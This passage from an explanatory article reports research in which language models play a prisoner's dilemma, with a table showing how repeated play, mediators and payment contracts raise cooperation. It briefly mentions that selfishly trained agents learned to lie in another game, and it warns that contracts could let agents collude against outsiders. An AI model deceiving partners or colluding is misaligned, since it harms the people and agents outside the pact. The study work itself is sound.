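Tewolde and colleagues then added outside mechanisms that can give even selfish agents a reason to cooperate. In the table, a score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the score after a simulation in which models with higher payoffs gradually replaced the others.

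| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with a record of their past actions | 0.32 | Not measured |
| The same, with records of their past partners too | 0.23 | Not measured |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

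In their prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Suppose a contract requires a lone defector to give its partner 2. The defector then keeps 1 and the partner gets 2, so each player earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

A mediator could announce that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate their moves to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then earns 2 instead of 1 if the other player also delegates, and the same as defecting otherwise. The models wrote their own contracts and mediator rules and voted on which to use.

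Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these mechanisms can support full cooperation at an equilibrium, provided that further rounds are likely enough in the repeated versions. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, so theory alone doesn't predict which mechanism will work best. Records of past behaviour helped least, partly because the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record.

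Selection removed cooperative rewards in Cleanup, but it increased cooperation here because the mechanisms made cooperation the more rewarding choice. However, the simulation selected among only six existing models, none of which had been trained to exploit the mechanisms. Selfish training produced lying in Trust-and-Split, which suggests that agents trained this way could find weaknesses that these models missed. Tewolde and colleagues leave tests with purpose-built agents to future work.

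A contract can also leave one side with most of the gains. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 under contracts, which Tewolde and colleagues attribute partly to its being too nice.

Repeated play requires only that agents recognise each other and expect to meet again, whereas contracts and mediators need someone to enforce payments or carry out the announced rule. Contracts and mediators could also help a few agents collude against everyone else, like the pacts between agents with difference rewards, so whoever runs them would need to watch for harm to agents outside the agreement.
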